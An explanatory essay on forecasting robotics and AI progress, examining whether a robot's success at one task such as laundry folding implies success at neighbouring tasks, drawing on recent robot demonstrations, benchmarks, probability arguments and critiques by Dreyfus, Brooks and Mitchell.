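# Whether solving one task implies solving neighbouring tasks in robotics and AI forecasting

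## What it means for one solved task to imply another

Forecasters of robotics and artificial intelligence often reason that because a machine has done one task, it or a similar machine will soon do the next. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a 30-second video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, folding a shirt. A viewer could easily conclude that Optimus would soon do the laundry.

Musk encouraged the thought. IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video* reports that he conceded a person had operated the robot remotely, but said it would "certainly" come to fold shirts autonomously and in any environment. Creative Bloq's *Elon’s laundry robot has healed my tech existentialism* recounts that some viewers had already spotted a hand at the edge of the frame that seemed to steer the machine. The video was therefore good evidence that the robot's arms and hands could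 fold a shirt under human control. Any further conclusion was an inference, and people commonly treat three different inferences as one.

### Three inferences

One such inference goes from a hard task to an easier one. After two of Figure's humanoid robots made a bed, techAU's *The end of house chores?* argued that machines able to handle a duvet could eventually manage laundry, dishwashing and floor cleaning. This assumes a single scale of difficulty on which handling a duvet ranks above washing dishes, but the tasks that are hard for robots are often not the ones that are hard for people. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record. Yet no robot can reliably do the whole laundry process, as Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University pointed out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*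 (2026). Roboticists call this reversal Moravec's paradox, in which many tasks that people find hard are easy for machines, and vice versa.

A different inference is from one task to another that looks similar and is about as hard, such as from folding a shirt to folding a skirt. A person who can do one can do the other. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a robot model for handling cloth, was trained on folding data that included 21.9 hours of shirts, 8.4 of skirts, 3.7 of trousers and 3.0 of towels, and the paper reports results for each item separately. This suggests that the model's makers did not want to rely on the resemblance, though it does not prove that a robot trained on shirts alone would fail with a skirt.

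People can also infer too much about a single task by treating a demonstration as evidence of reliable use. This mistake is easy to miss because the name of the task stays the same. In January 2026 LG showed reporters a home robot that folded a towel in 30 seconds. A human handler had first laid the towel out in front of it, and the robot could not fetch one from a hamper, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a test of seven robot models, one model folded a towel in two of five trials under conditions like those of its training and in none of five under changed conditions. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, but a drop under changed conditions is typical.

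A viewer who sees a robot fold one shirt and concludes that "it can do the laundry" makes all three inferences at once. Doing the laundry includes carrying a basket, which seems easier than folding a shirt, and folding trousers and towels, which seems similar. It also includes doing all of this again the next week, in a different room, without a person controlling the robot.

### When a task counts as solved

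In a forecast, a task is a job with a stated goal, setting and standard of success, such as folding any shirt in any home nine times in ten. Calling it solved is a claim about at least the success rate, the speed and the setting, and a robot can do well on one of these but poorly on another. According to Popular Science, the French start-up Gobano Robotics says its machine folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a success rate of 99.5 percent. It worked at 68 percent of a human's throughput and handled only white towels from a heap. The laundry's owner might reasonably call that solved, but a family with a mixed basket of laundry would not.

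Sunday, a Californian start-up that makes a wheeled home robot named Memo, has proposed a more demanding convention. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) defines a "Solve" by performance, scope (the homes, objects and starting positions for which the company claims that performance) and adaptation cost (the extra data, training or human help that each new site requires). Memo folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1 percent) in homes new to it, at a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds each and with no training on site. The declared scope excluded socks, bras and underwear. Sunday ran and graded the test itself, although it fixed the scope and marking scheme beforehand. In the autumn the company put Memo into 20 households. The Chinese technology reporter 周 (2026) gave its figures in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*: 121 folding jobs, 1,860 garments, and no remote control for 99.8 percent of the working time. This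 last figure is a share of working time rather than a success rate, so it is not comparable with the 99.1 percent from the earlier test.

"Failure" also needs a definition, because evaluations differ in what they count as one. *ALOE* (2026), which describes a method for improving robot models after their initial training, specifies a shirt-folding task down to the dimensions of the basket. Its list of failures includes closing the gripper on nothing, picking up several layers of cloth and flattening the garment again halfway through. Sunday lets the robot retry and counts the extra time. A slow, fumbling fold that ends in a neat stack would therefore succeed under Sunday's rules but fail under those of *ALOE*.

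### Neighbours to a person and neighbours to a machine

A neighbouring task is one that resembles a solved task or seems easier, and a forecaster has to specify to whom. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes generalisation as carrying knowledge or skill from particular examples to new contexts. People can do this from a handful of examples because they have a lifetime's common sense about objects and causes, while statistical learning systems depend mostly on correlations in their data. The paper notes that the mathematical theory of these systems mainly covers new cases drawn from the same source as the training examples, and that there is no general guarantee for other cases.

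How close two tasks are for a machine depends largely on its training data and what the body must do, and little on what people call the chore. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models controlling robots in simulated environments. The best models' success rates were 35 to 38 percentage points higher than the middling models' on assembly and on picking up and placing objects, but only 3 points higher on cloth tasks. All four leading models failed to fold a towel in half. Putting a towel on a shelf and folding it are similar jobs to a person, but they were far apart for these models. By contrast, Sunday's system, built on a large store of recorded human movements, folds most garments without trouble.

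### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot

Most current robot systems of this type learn in two stages. Developers first pretrain them on large and varied data, then fine-tune them with a short round of training on data for one task. A foundation model is a broadly pretrained model meant to be adapted to many uses. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Scientific American used tea-making to illustrate the benefit of pretraining: a model pretrained on text and images already contains information about teapots and water before anyone trains it to pour.

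Sunday tested how pretraining affects whether a robot's success in familiar settings carries over to new ones. It gave the same fine-tuning to versions of its model with different amounts of pretraining, then tested each version 50 times in the settings used for fine-tuning and 50 times in new ones. With no pretraining, the robot succeeded in 96 percent of attempts in the familiar settings and 14 percent in the new ones. With about an eighth of the pretraining data, the rates were 100 and 90 percent, and with all of it, both were 100 percent. Tests in the familiar settings alone would have shown little difference between the version with no pretraining and the version with all of it.

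"Zero-shot" describes performance without any training data from the task or place under test. The term is ambiguous because a system can lack data about one thing and have plenty about another. Sunday's 99.1 percent was zero-shot for the homes and the particular garments, but the company had trained the model extensively to fold. Some researchers specify what was new in the test. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports better clothes-folding by a real robot and states that the test varied the arrangement of the objects but used the same objects and tasks as training.

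### Four kinds of spillover

Spillover here means that solving one task also solves another, makes it easier to solve, or means it is solved sooner. It takes four forms, which differ in how much work the second task still needs.

Direct spillover occurs when the same system does the new task with no further training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's model folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder put the success rate at 80 percent on T-shirts, which the company says matched experienced human operators on their first attempt with that robot. This was a familiar chore on a new robot body. The result is still notable, since Fung argues in The Conversation that a skill learnt with one set of joints, grippers and cameras does not install on another robot like an app.

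In spillover after adaptation, the same system does the new task after a little extra data or training. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an earlier model on household challenges chosen by an outsider, and since October 2026 the company has invited customers to upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots. The amount of data can determine whether adaptation works. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested π0, an older model from the same company, on folding shorts. The model failed all 50 trials when trained on 100 demonstrations but succeeded in 52 percent of trials when trained on 200. Three rival models never succeeded with either amount.

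Spillover by method means that the technique works on the new task, but somebody must train or build a new system. Figure showed its Helix model turning packages on a conveyor and later folding towels. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* refers to "the same model", while the company's August 2025 announcement, reproduced in Futurism's *Existential Choring*, described the same architecture and "only new data". On the second description, this is spillover by method, because Figure reused the design but trained it anew. If Figure instead continued from the package model with a small amount of folding data, the case belongs under adaptation, but outsiders cannot tell from a video which of these happened.

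Indirect spillover works through money, people, tools or faster research. In November 2025 Sunday Robotics introduced an earlier model that cleared a table, loaded a dishwasher and made espresso. The following March it raised $165 million to put robots into homes, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). If those demonstrations helped persuade investors, loading a dishwasher contributed to folding laundry through funding, without any skill transferring between the tasks.

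A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Somebody who watched Helix turn packages and predicted that Figure's approach would also fold towels was right. They would have had no support for predicting that the package-turning robot could already fold towels, since Figure itself credits new data for that skill. Similarly, Memo had loaded dishwashers on video, yet Sunday confined its home trial to laundry. The same base model is learning to vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee, but none of these has yet met the company's own standard. Sunday says that "Each Solve makes the next one easier," which is a claim about how much work it takes to adapt the model to a new task. The natural test is whether the second Solve takes less data and time than the first, but there has been only one so far.

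### AI-complete tasks

Researchers call a task AI-complete if solving it would require solving artificial intelligence as a whole. Solving such a task would have the strongest conceivable spillover to other tasks. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science. Mathematicians can prove that every problem in a certain large class converts into an NP-complete one, so a fast solution to that problem would yield fast solutions to all the rest. Nobody has such a proof for AI-complete tasks, so calling a task AI-complete expresses a belief about how much it demands.

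When a machine does a task that was considered AI-complete, one can conclude either that general intelligence has arrived or that the task never needed it. Researchers once considered computer vision and natural language understanding AI-complete. Sunday describes housework as a practical test of general intelligence in a physical body, which comes close to calling it AI-complete. Folding alone evidently is not AI-complete, since a model can succeed at folding 99 percent of the time and still be unreliable with a zip.

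### The claim as a probability

A forecaster does better to ask how much success at task A should raise the probability of success at task B, since A usually does not guarantee B. Success at A is evidence for B only if it is more likely in worlds where B follows soon than in worlds where B does not.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives task B a 20 percent chance of being solved within two years. She thinks that A's success has a probability of 0.6 if B will follow in that time and 0.3 if it will not. Out of 100 possible worlds, B follows in 20, and A succeeds in 12 of those. B does not follow in the other 80, and A succeeds in 24 of those. Once A has succeeded, 36 worlds remain, and B follows in 12 of them:

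P(B given A) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33 percent

The quotient 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which solving A multiplies the odds of solving B. Had A been equally likely in both sorts of world, the ratio would have been 1 and the forecast would have stayed at 20 percent, however impressive A looked. Raising the forecast from 20 percent to 50 percent takes a ratio of 4, and raising it to 80 percent takes 16. A ratio below 1 is possible, for instance if a team neglects B in order to finish A.

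A person controlled the robot in the Optimus video, so Tesla could have made the clip about as easily if autonomous folding were ten years away as if it were imminent. The clip's likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1 as evidence about autonomy, but much higher as evidence that the robot's hands could manage a shirt at all. Sunday's 785 attempts were strong evidence about folding in the next 20 homes, because a robot that could not cope with ordinary homes would have been very unlikely to fail only seven times.

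The results of Sunday's home trial are weaker evidence about other chores than about folding. When Sunday published them, 周 found one commenter asking whether the robot, Memo, could also iron, make beds and put clothes away. How strongly the folding results suggest that Memo can iron depends on why it folds well. They should be much stronger evidence if pretraining gave Memo a broad command of cloth than if engineers spent months correcting failed folds.

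## The case that solving a hard task brings its neighbours with it

People who expect Memo to iron because it can fold have offered four reasons why folding should lead to ironing. All intelligent behaviour might rest on a few principles that any hard task requires. The hard task might contain the easier one. A single model might learn things that are useful for many tasks. Or capable AI might speed up the research that the remaining tasks need. People often conflate these reasons, but each depends on a different assumption, so a forecaster can accept one and reject the others.

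### A common core

The common-core argument is the oldest, and its test case was chess. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a chess program called NSS in the late 1950s (Chessprogramming wiki, *Herbert Simon*). According to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), the first AI researchers believed that a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour. They thought they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, then apply them to other work that requires intelligence.

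There was evidence for this belief. People need years of study to play chess well, and psychologists had found that players draw on reasoning, search, perception and memory. Chess also has clear rules and gives quick results. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called it the fruit fly of AI in 1965. Biologists study fruit flies because they reproduce quickly, and hope that the findings hold for other species. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, stated the general claim that any intellectual endeavour of sufficient scope requires the same functions, such as representation, problem-solving methods, recognition and the acquisition of knowledge. If so, a machine that masters one such endeavour already has those functions and should be well placed to master others, however different they look.

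The argument depends on a task requiring the same abilities from a machine as from a person. Newell's evidence about chess came from human players. A program can list its legal moves and the possible replies several turns ahead, score the resulting positions, and choose the move with the best guaranteed outcome. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), points out that this method needs none of the human abilities Newell had in mind, and that building a chess champion taught researchers little about human thought. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, observed that chess programs rely on the limited number of moves available at each turn. A robot holding a crumpled shirt has no such short list of moves.

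The common-core argument therefore fails when a task has a shortcut that works only for that task. Intelligence may still have a common core, but chess was a poor test of it, and experts could not easily tell this beforehand. Chollet notes that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the full range of rational thought. Anyone who makes the same argument today about mathematics or programming has to explain why a machine could not have used a shortcut to succeed at those too.

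### Containment

A robot that makes tea has to pick up the kettle. If it makes tea in eight attempts out of ten, it must have picked up the kettle in at least eight. More generally, if success at a hard task H always requires success at an easier part E in the same attempt, then:

P(E) ≥ P(H)

Solving a hard task logically implies solving an easier one if every success at the hard task is also a success at the easier one. This holds only for the setting and standard of the original task. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) includes a simulated chore of moving every piece of laundry from a chair into a washing machine. A robot that did this reliably could also put one sock from that chair into that machine. It might still fail to take the sock out again, which is a different movement and not part of the chore.

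The guaranteed success rate can also be very low. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models steer a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 percent of its attempts, so containment guarantees very little about how well it can grasp. It touched and grasped objects less often than an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, but completed more tasks because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and adjustments. A forecaster who used completed tasks to predict which model grasped objects more often would have been wrong.

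A machine can also skip a part of a task that a person would have to do. To answer "In which country was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a person first works out who the author was and then recalls where she was born. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) tested three systems on two-step questions and on the simple questions inside them. The systems often got the two-step question right but at least one of the simple ones wrong, because they had learnt to match local patterns in the text. Such a system might answer the *Frankenstein* question by picking the only country mentioned near the book's title. The inequality does not apply in that case, because the machine can succeed at H without doing E. These systems are much older than today's language models, but the same exception applies to any solver that finds a way to skip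 a part.

Solving the parts of a task does not guarantee solving the whole. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models could answer two simple questions correctly and still fail the question that combined them, at rates of up to 18 percent.

Containment helps a forecaster only if the machine does the part on the way to the whole and can also do it separately. Programs written in ordinary code can meet both conditions. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write programs to control robots and save useful routines for later. One model, Kimi K3, had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without saved routines, its program brought the gripper's fingers down on the banana and failed all ten tests. With a routine for gripping bananas, saved from an earlier task, it passed all ten. Across the study, routines for grasping and control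 carried over to new tasks and simulators, but solutions to particular tasks did not. A neural network that goes straight from camera images to movements has no separate routines to extract, so testers have to check whether it can do each part alone.

### Shared learning

The shared-learning argument draws on the recent history of language models. Developers used to build one system to translate and another to answer questions, each with its own training data. The newsletter Understanding AI describes OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, as the first single model that could do a wide variety of tasks, from translation to trivia, without training for each. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text.

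A neural network converts its input into an internal list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from that. Training on one task preserves the information that helps with that task. A network that learns only to sort film reviews into positive and negative has to represent tone, but it can ignore most of the plot.

Now suppose developers train one network to predict the next word in all kinds of text. When an English sentence precedes its French translation, representing the meaning of the English helps the network predict the French. When a question precedes its answer, representing facts about the world helps. Errors on both kinds of text adjust the same parameters, so training strengthens representations that are useful in many places. A new task may then need only a new use of what is already there, which a user can request in a prompt. In symbols, the output for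 task k is:

output_k = h_k(φ(x))

Here x is the input, φ is the shared representation and h_k is the part specific to task k. Training φ takes most of the data, but developers do it only once. Each further task needs only its own h_k, which can be small.

This saves work only if φ preserves the information the new task needs. The argument fails if the training data never contained that information, as when a robot must feel how hard it is gripping but its model was trained only on images. It can also fail when tasks conflict and adjusting the parameters for one makes the model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer.

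In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale pretraining on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in simulation. He explains that the approach suited text because almost every new web page contained something novel, so models kept learning and did not simply memorise. Robotics would need a similar supply of novelty.

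In Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, shared learning helped with the part of the task that the broad data covered, but the rest had to be learnt from robots. Google took a model trained on images and text and taught it to output robot movements as strings of numbers. Asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot moved it towards her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that this was when he became convinced that knowledge from the internet could guide a robot. He also called the result "totally unimpressive" as a display of what robots could do. The internet data supplied only the knowledge of who Swift was. To teach the movements, people had operated 13 robots by remote control for 17 months, performing more than 130,000 tasks.

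Tesla makes a similar claim about machines with very different bodies. Its *AI & Robotics* page says the company believes an approach based on AI for vision and planning is the only way to a general solution for self-driving cars, two-legged robots "and beyond". This means that the same method can work for all these machines, which is a weaker claim than that learning to drive teaches a model much about walking or handling objects. In October 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Optimus lacks the vast fleet from which Tesla gathers data for its cars, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks, which suggests that it does not expect its driving data to be enough.

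### Help from AI itself

Progress in programming could help with folding even if the two tasks have nothing in common. A model that is very good at programming could help people build better robots, or operate robots itself by writing code. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation on 17 August 2026, develops this argument. But it concedes at the start that robotics has so far been "only weakly coupled" to progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

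According to a post on ameliakmichael's Substack, new frontier models have usually made little difference to robots. Many robot models contain a smaller model that interprets images and instructions, but it is rarely a frontier one. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Once such a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, a better one does not necessarily make the arm move better.

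The author thinks this could change suddenly once frontier models reach some level of ability. They might control robots directly, or make the high-level decisions and leave the movements to specialised controllers. They might build much more realistic simulations, so developers could train robots with less data from real ones. Current simulations represent friction poorly, for example, which matters when a hand manipulates a delicate object. Frontier models might also work out robot movements from existing videos, which show what people did but not what commands a robot would need. Or they might invent better training methods. Forecasts based on how quickly companies are collecting robot data would then underestimate the speed of progress.

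This argument depends on the unstated premise that a capable model can supply what robotics lacks. Epoch AI notes that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1 percent of the training compute of frontier models in other domains, and that a lack of compute does not seem to be holding them back. AI can help a great deal if the obstacle is poor methods or slow programming, but it may help much less if the obstacle is a shortage of data that only real robots can collect. The essay treats such a shortage as a real possibility, and suggests that the failure of coding agents to speed up robotics dramatically by August might be evidence for it.

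Direct control has advanced quickly since then. In September, Isola described in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) how a language model could operate any robot with an internet connection, so that one update to the model could improve many kinds of robot at once. He also warned of delays between commands and uncertain reliability. In November, the evaluation company Playground ranked general language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every specialised robot model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that relative robot capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year to August.

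"Weakly coupled" no longer describes the top of that index, but it is unclear how much of the gain is spillover. Across 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too. The new leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did far better than expected from its coding scores, and Playground believes that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots. If so, part of the improvement came from work on robotics itself. Playground says that public results are not yet enough to tell. The leading language model is also still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, it fully finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

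The evidence on simulation is mixed. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026), a company account, describes developers using frontier models to assemble simulations. *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий* (2026) reports that four AI agents at MIT designed 12,774 robots for an obstacle course and tested designs in simulation. Researchers built 135 of those that passed, and 66 percent coped with the real obstacles. Tyres slipped and gears came apart, even though the researchers had adjusted the simulator using real measurements. When the agents could watch videos of the real robots failing and revise their work, success at the two easier levels of difficulty rose from 73 to 93 percent.

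*ENPIRE* (2026) offers similar evidence. Coding agents improved robots' performance by repeatedly resetting the scene, running an attempt, checking the result and revising the method. They reached a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as cutting a zip tie. The agents took over much of the researchers' work, but they needed eight two-armed robot stations to practise on. The research-help argument fails to the extent that practising on robots or building hardware remains the slowest step.

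### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | A system that masters one hard task soon masters very different ones with little change | Systems that excel at one hard task remain useless at others |
| Containment | A system does each part, tested separately in the same setting, at least as often as the whole | A system completes the whole but fails its parts when tested on them separately |
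| Shared learning | Broader pretraining reduces the data needed for a new task, especially where the earlier data covers what it requires | New tasks need as much data as before, or broader training makes performance worse |
| Help from AI | Robotics speeds up after general models improve, even without much more robot data | General models improve while robotics keeps to the pace of data collection and hardware |

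The same success can support different arguments depending on how it came about. Suppose Memo can iron a year from now. If it needed only a few hours of ironing data, that would support the shared-learning argument. If Sunday had to collect as much data as it did for folding, but AI agents did most of the engineering, that would support the research-help argument. If ironing took as much data and as many engineers as folding did, none of the four arguments would explain the success.

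## The case that a success says little about neighbouring tasks

Sceptics hold that when a machine succeeds at a task, forecasters learn about that task and little else. They will not be surprised if Sunday needs as much data and as many engineers for ironing as it did for folding. The best-known sceptics are the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has catalogued the errors of reasoning that they object to.

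### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that optimism about AI rested on a "first-step fallacy", in which people took a limited early success as grounds for predicting that the whole project would succeed. Climbing a hill gives no reason to think that more climbing will lead to the sky, because there may be an obstacle ahead that the climber has not yet met.

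Dreyfus took up the term to describe researchers who believe they have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell found the same language in later announcements, such as IBM's description of its Watson system as "a first step into cognitive systems".

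Monkeys would climb trees whether or not trees led to the moon, so the climb has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to raise or lower a forecast. The fallacy shows that an inference is unsupported, but its conclusion may still be true. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, gives an example that counts against his own position. Many researchers were sure that backpropagation, the algorithm that trains today's neural networks, had no future, but after thirty years it led to deep learning.

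Dreyfus himself drew a stronger conclusion than the fallacy supports. He argued that digital computers could manage only some kinds of intelligent activity, including draughts but not chess, and that researchers had nearly reached the limit. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a caustic MIT memo, replied that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that nobody could solve the problem. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

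For Papert, chess and draughts differed in quantity. A player has about 7 legal moves in a typical draughts position and about 30 in chess. A program that looks six moves ahead therefore has to consider:

7⁶ ≈ 118,000 sequences in draughts, and 30⁶ = 729,000,000 in chess

That is about 6,200 times as many, but the work is of the same kind, so faster computers and better ways of discarding bad moves were able to close the gap. Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that learnt from experience in 1959. Around 1967, Dreyfus lost to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt in a game that Papert had arranged. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess therefore followed draughts after about eight years if the standard is beating Dreyfus, and after 38 if it is beating Kasparov. Dreyfus was wrong about what was possible, but anyone who expected a champion chess program soon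 after Samuel's program would have been decades too early.

Papert conceded that AI would deserve ridicule if its hopes rested on ignoring demonstrable differences between the areas where it had succeeded and those it was trying to enter. Both men therefore thought that a forecaster has to compare the tasks, which requires knowing how the machine succeeded. People tend to assume it succeeded the way a person would.

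### Performance and competence

Brooks described in MIT Technology Review in 2017 how people estimate one ability from another. In his example, a visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions, gets a confident and sensible answer, and decides to ask her how to pay on the bus as well. This inference works because people who know the streets usually know the buses too.

Brooks imagined a person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park. We assume that this person also knows roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer any questions. Brooks calls what a system does in such a case its performance, and the wider ability of a person who does the same thing competence. It is a mistake to infer from a machine's performance that it has this competence.

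His example from 2015 shows how large the gap can be. A program correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. It might have learnt to detect patches that looked like eyes and feet. But it had no way to check whether they were in plausible positions, so it could also have labelled a collage of scattered body parts as a baby. It also could not have worked out where a robot should put its hands to pick the baby up.

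Brooks later made this the first of *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: observers who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and usually overestimate it wildly. His second law is that most successful AI systems have a person somewhere in the loop, so that person may account for part of the performance. He mentions shops where customers could supposedly pick up goods and walk out while AI worked out the bill. Brooks says remote workers spent an hour or more per customer watching videos to see what each had taken.

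Mitchell's paper suggests that people overestimate what a success shows partly because of the names researchers give their work. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could show that it understood anything. Mitchell applies the same criticism to tests. When models outscored people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Readers would have had to ask what the dataset contained if it had been given a neutral name like G0034.

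Another cause is that people judge difficulty by their own effort. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Mitchell objects that such tasks seem easy because evolution has made perception and movement unconscious. People do not notice this work, so they leave it out when they judge how hard a task is.

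She also questions the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and that the body only supplies inputs and carries out commands. If that assumption is wrong, a model trained on everything ever written about ironing may still lack much of what a robot needs to iron.

The strongest objection to this part of the case is that AI has changed since the critics described it. A current chatbot that accepts images can answer all of Brooks's questions about Frisbees. In 2017 he explained that machine learning was narrow because each new problem needed its own code, training data and learning structure. A model pretrained on broad data needs none of these to answer a new question about a photo. For questions of this kind, treating the machine like the helpful stranger now works fairly well.

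Some people conclude that machines already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports one argument for this, that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. Brooks's example of the stranger suggests a reply. Weak evidence is enough for a person because we already know that human abilities occur together, whereas somebody has to establish which of a machine's abilities do. But a language model's record covers thousands of varied tasks, so it is far better evidence about the next written task than a single caption was about knowledge of Frisbees. It is much weaker evidence about a physical task such as handling a button.

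*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking all minds on a single scale. It concludes that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. It also concludes that a capable system's failure on something obvious does not by itself show that the system lacks general intelligence.

### Shortcuts

Chess programs succeeded through a shortcut that most other tasks do not offer, and neural networks can also succeed through shortcuts. Mitchell describes how these networks learn statistical associations that give the right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons. The networks fail when those associations no longer hold. A shortcut makes success at task A likely even if task B is far from solved, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

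Robots can take physical shortcuts too. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that suction grippers have become much better than any jointed robot hand at picking items out of jumbled piles. A suction cup bends to fit the object and the vacuum holds it, so the robot doesn't need to control any fingers. Packaging companies choose plastics that the cups will not tear. A video of a robot emptying a bin of parcels is therefore poor evidence that robots can handle a shirt.

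He makes a similar point about humanoid robots that dance and somersault. Their makers optimise these routines for particular hard floors and walls, and the robots do not sense and respond to their surroundings as they move. A cluttered home, where a robot could slip on a towel, lacks the conditions these routines depend on.

Testers can look for shortcuts by changing a task so that the shortcut fails but the skill still works. In a December 2025 keynote, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, Mitchell said that AI systems had beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggled, in unhumanlike ways, with real tasks that need those abilities. She thought poor experimental methods might partly explain this. In her write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she recommends borrowing methods from researchers who study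 babies and animals, who also cannot assume that a correct response means what it would in an adult. This is a milder position than the claim that machines lack the abilities. If better tests show that a model has the skill, there is less reason to doubt that it will transfer.

### A missing skill

The neighbouring task may also need something that the solved task did not. Brooks made this argument about robot hands in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on robots that learn from demonstrations by operators, who guide them through a short activity hundreds of times. These robots generally have no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and no force feedback at the wrist. Holson guesses that they are accurate to within one to three centimetres.

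Despite these limitations, a robot can fold towels and T-shirts, because it can pinch the cloth, pull it and see the result. Holson's proposed challenges for humanoids include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fastening at least one button. A person would treat the shirt as just another piece of laundry, but a robot may have folded a thousand T-shirts without needing the fine finger control that fastening a button requires.

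Suppose robots need a sense of touch to button a shirt and have a 10 percent chance of gaining it within two years (the numbers here are invented). If they gain it, they have a 50 percent chance of buttoning shirts by then. The forecast for buttoning is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. If success at folding raises the 50 percent to 90 percent but leaves the chance of gaining touch unchanged, the forecast rises only to 9 percent, and no further success at folding can raise it above 10 percent.

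As evidence that touch matters, Brooks cites a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks adds that the skin of the human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

He then argues that more training data may not supply the missing skill. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, but people had already developed ways to record, store and transmit all three. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has developed comparable methods for touch, so videos of hands lack the information about force and touch that shared learning would need.

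The evidence supports Brooks less firmly than he suggests. Without feeling in her fingertips, the woman took longer to light the match but still managed it, although she could feel with the rest of her hand. Papert had also warned in 1968 against assuming that a machine must get a result the way a person does. Suction grippers, which Brooks praises, do some of a hand's work without anything like its sense of touch. Cameras close to the fingers might also replace some of that sense.

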